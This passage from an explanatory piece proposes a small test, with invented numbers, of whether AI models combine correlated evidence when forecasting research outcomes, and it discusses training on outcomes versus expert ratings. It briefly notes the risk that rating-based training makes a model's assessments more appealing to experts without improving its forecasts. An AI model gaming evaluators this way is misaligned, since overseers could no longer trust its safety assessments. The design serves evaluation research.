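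Models don't always do better than people in such comparisons. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), people given the same evidence as GPT-4o did better at predicting 100 advances in AI. GPT-4o is an old model, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

#### A small design with finished research

The following design, with invented numbers, tests whether a model can combine overlapping evidence:

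1. Collect 120 claims that researchers tested after the model's training data ends, such as "this method will also reduce misconduct in an independent audit". Choose them so that half held up, because otherwise a model could do well by always predicting success.
2. Arrange them in 24 groups of five that share a dataset, a method or an assumption.
3. For each claim, have an expert collect the evidence available before the result and remove any hint of what happened. At half an hour each, this takes 60 hours.
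4. With web search off, ask the model how likely each claim is to fail, and how likely all five in a group are to fail together.

Suppose the model gives every claim a 50% chance of failing, which is right on average. If it treats the claims as independent, it will predict that all five fail about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If all five failed in 6 of the 24 groups, the estimated rate is 25%, plus or minus about 17 percentage points, so even this small test would expose the error. This is also the error that matters for a safety assessment, where the danger is that all the evidence fails at once.

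The researchers can then train one copy of the model on the outcomes of single, older claims and another on experts' ratings of its written assessments, and compare the two. If the first copy improves on single claims but still answers 3% for the groups, training on this proxy hasn't taught it to combine evidence. If the second copy's ratings rise while its forecasts stay the same, the training has only made its assessments more appealing to the experts.

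The claims should come from different research topics than the training examples, and the researchers should drop any claim whose result the model can recall. The set also goes out of date, because a newer model may have been trained on the results. Bowkis and colleagues therefore suggest using weaker models with earlier training cut-offs, because more research has been finished since those dates. However, a training method that works on weaker models may not work on stronger ones.
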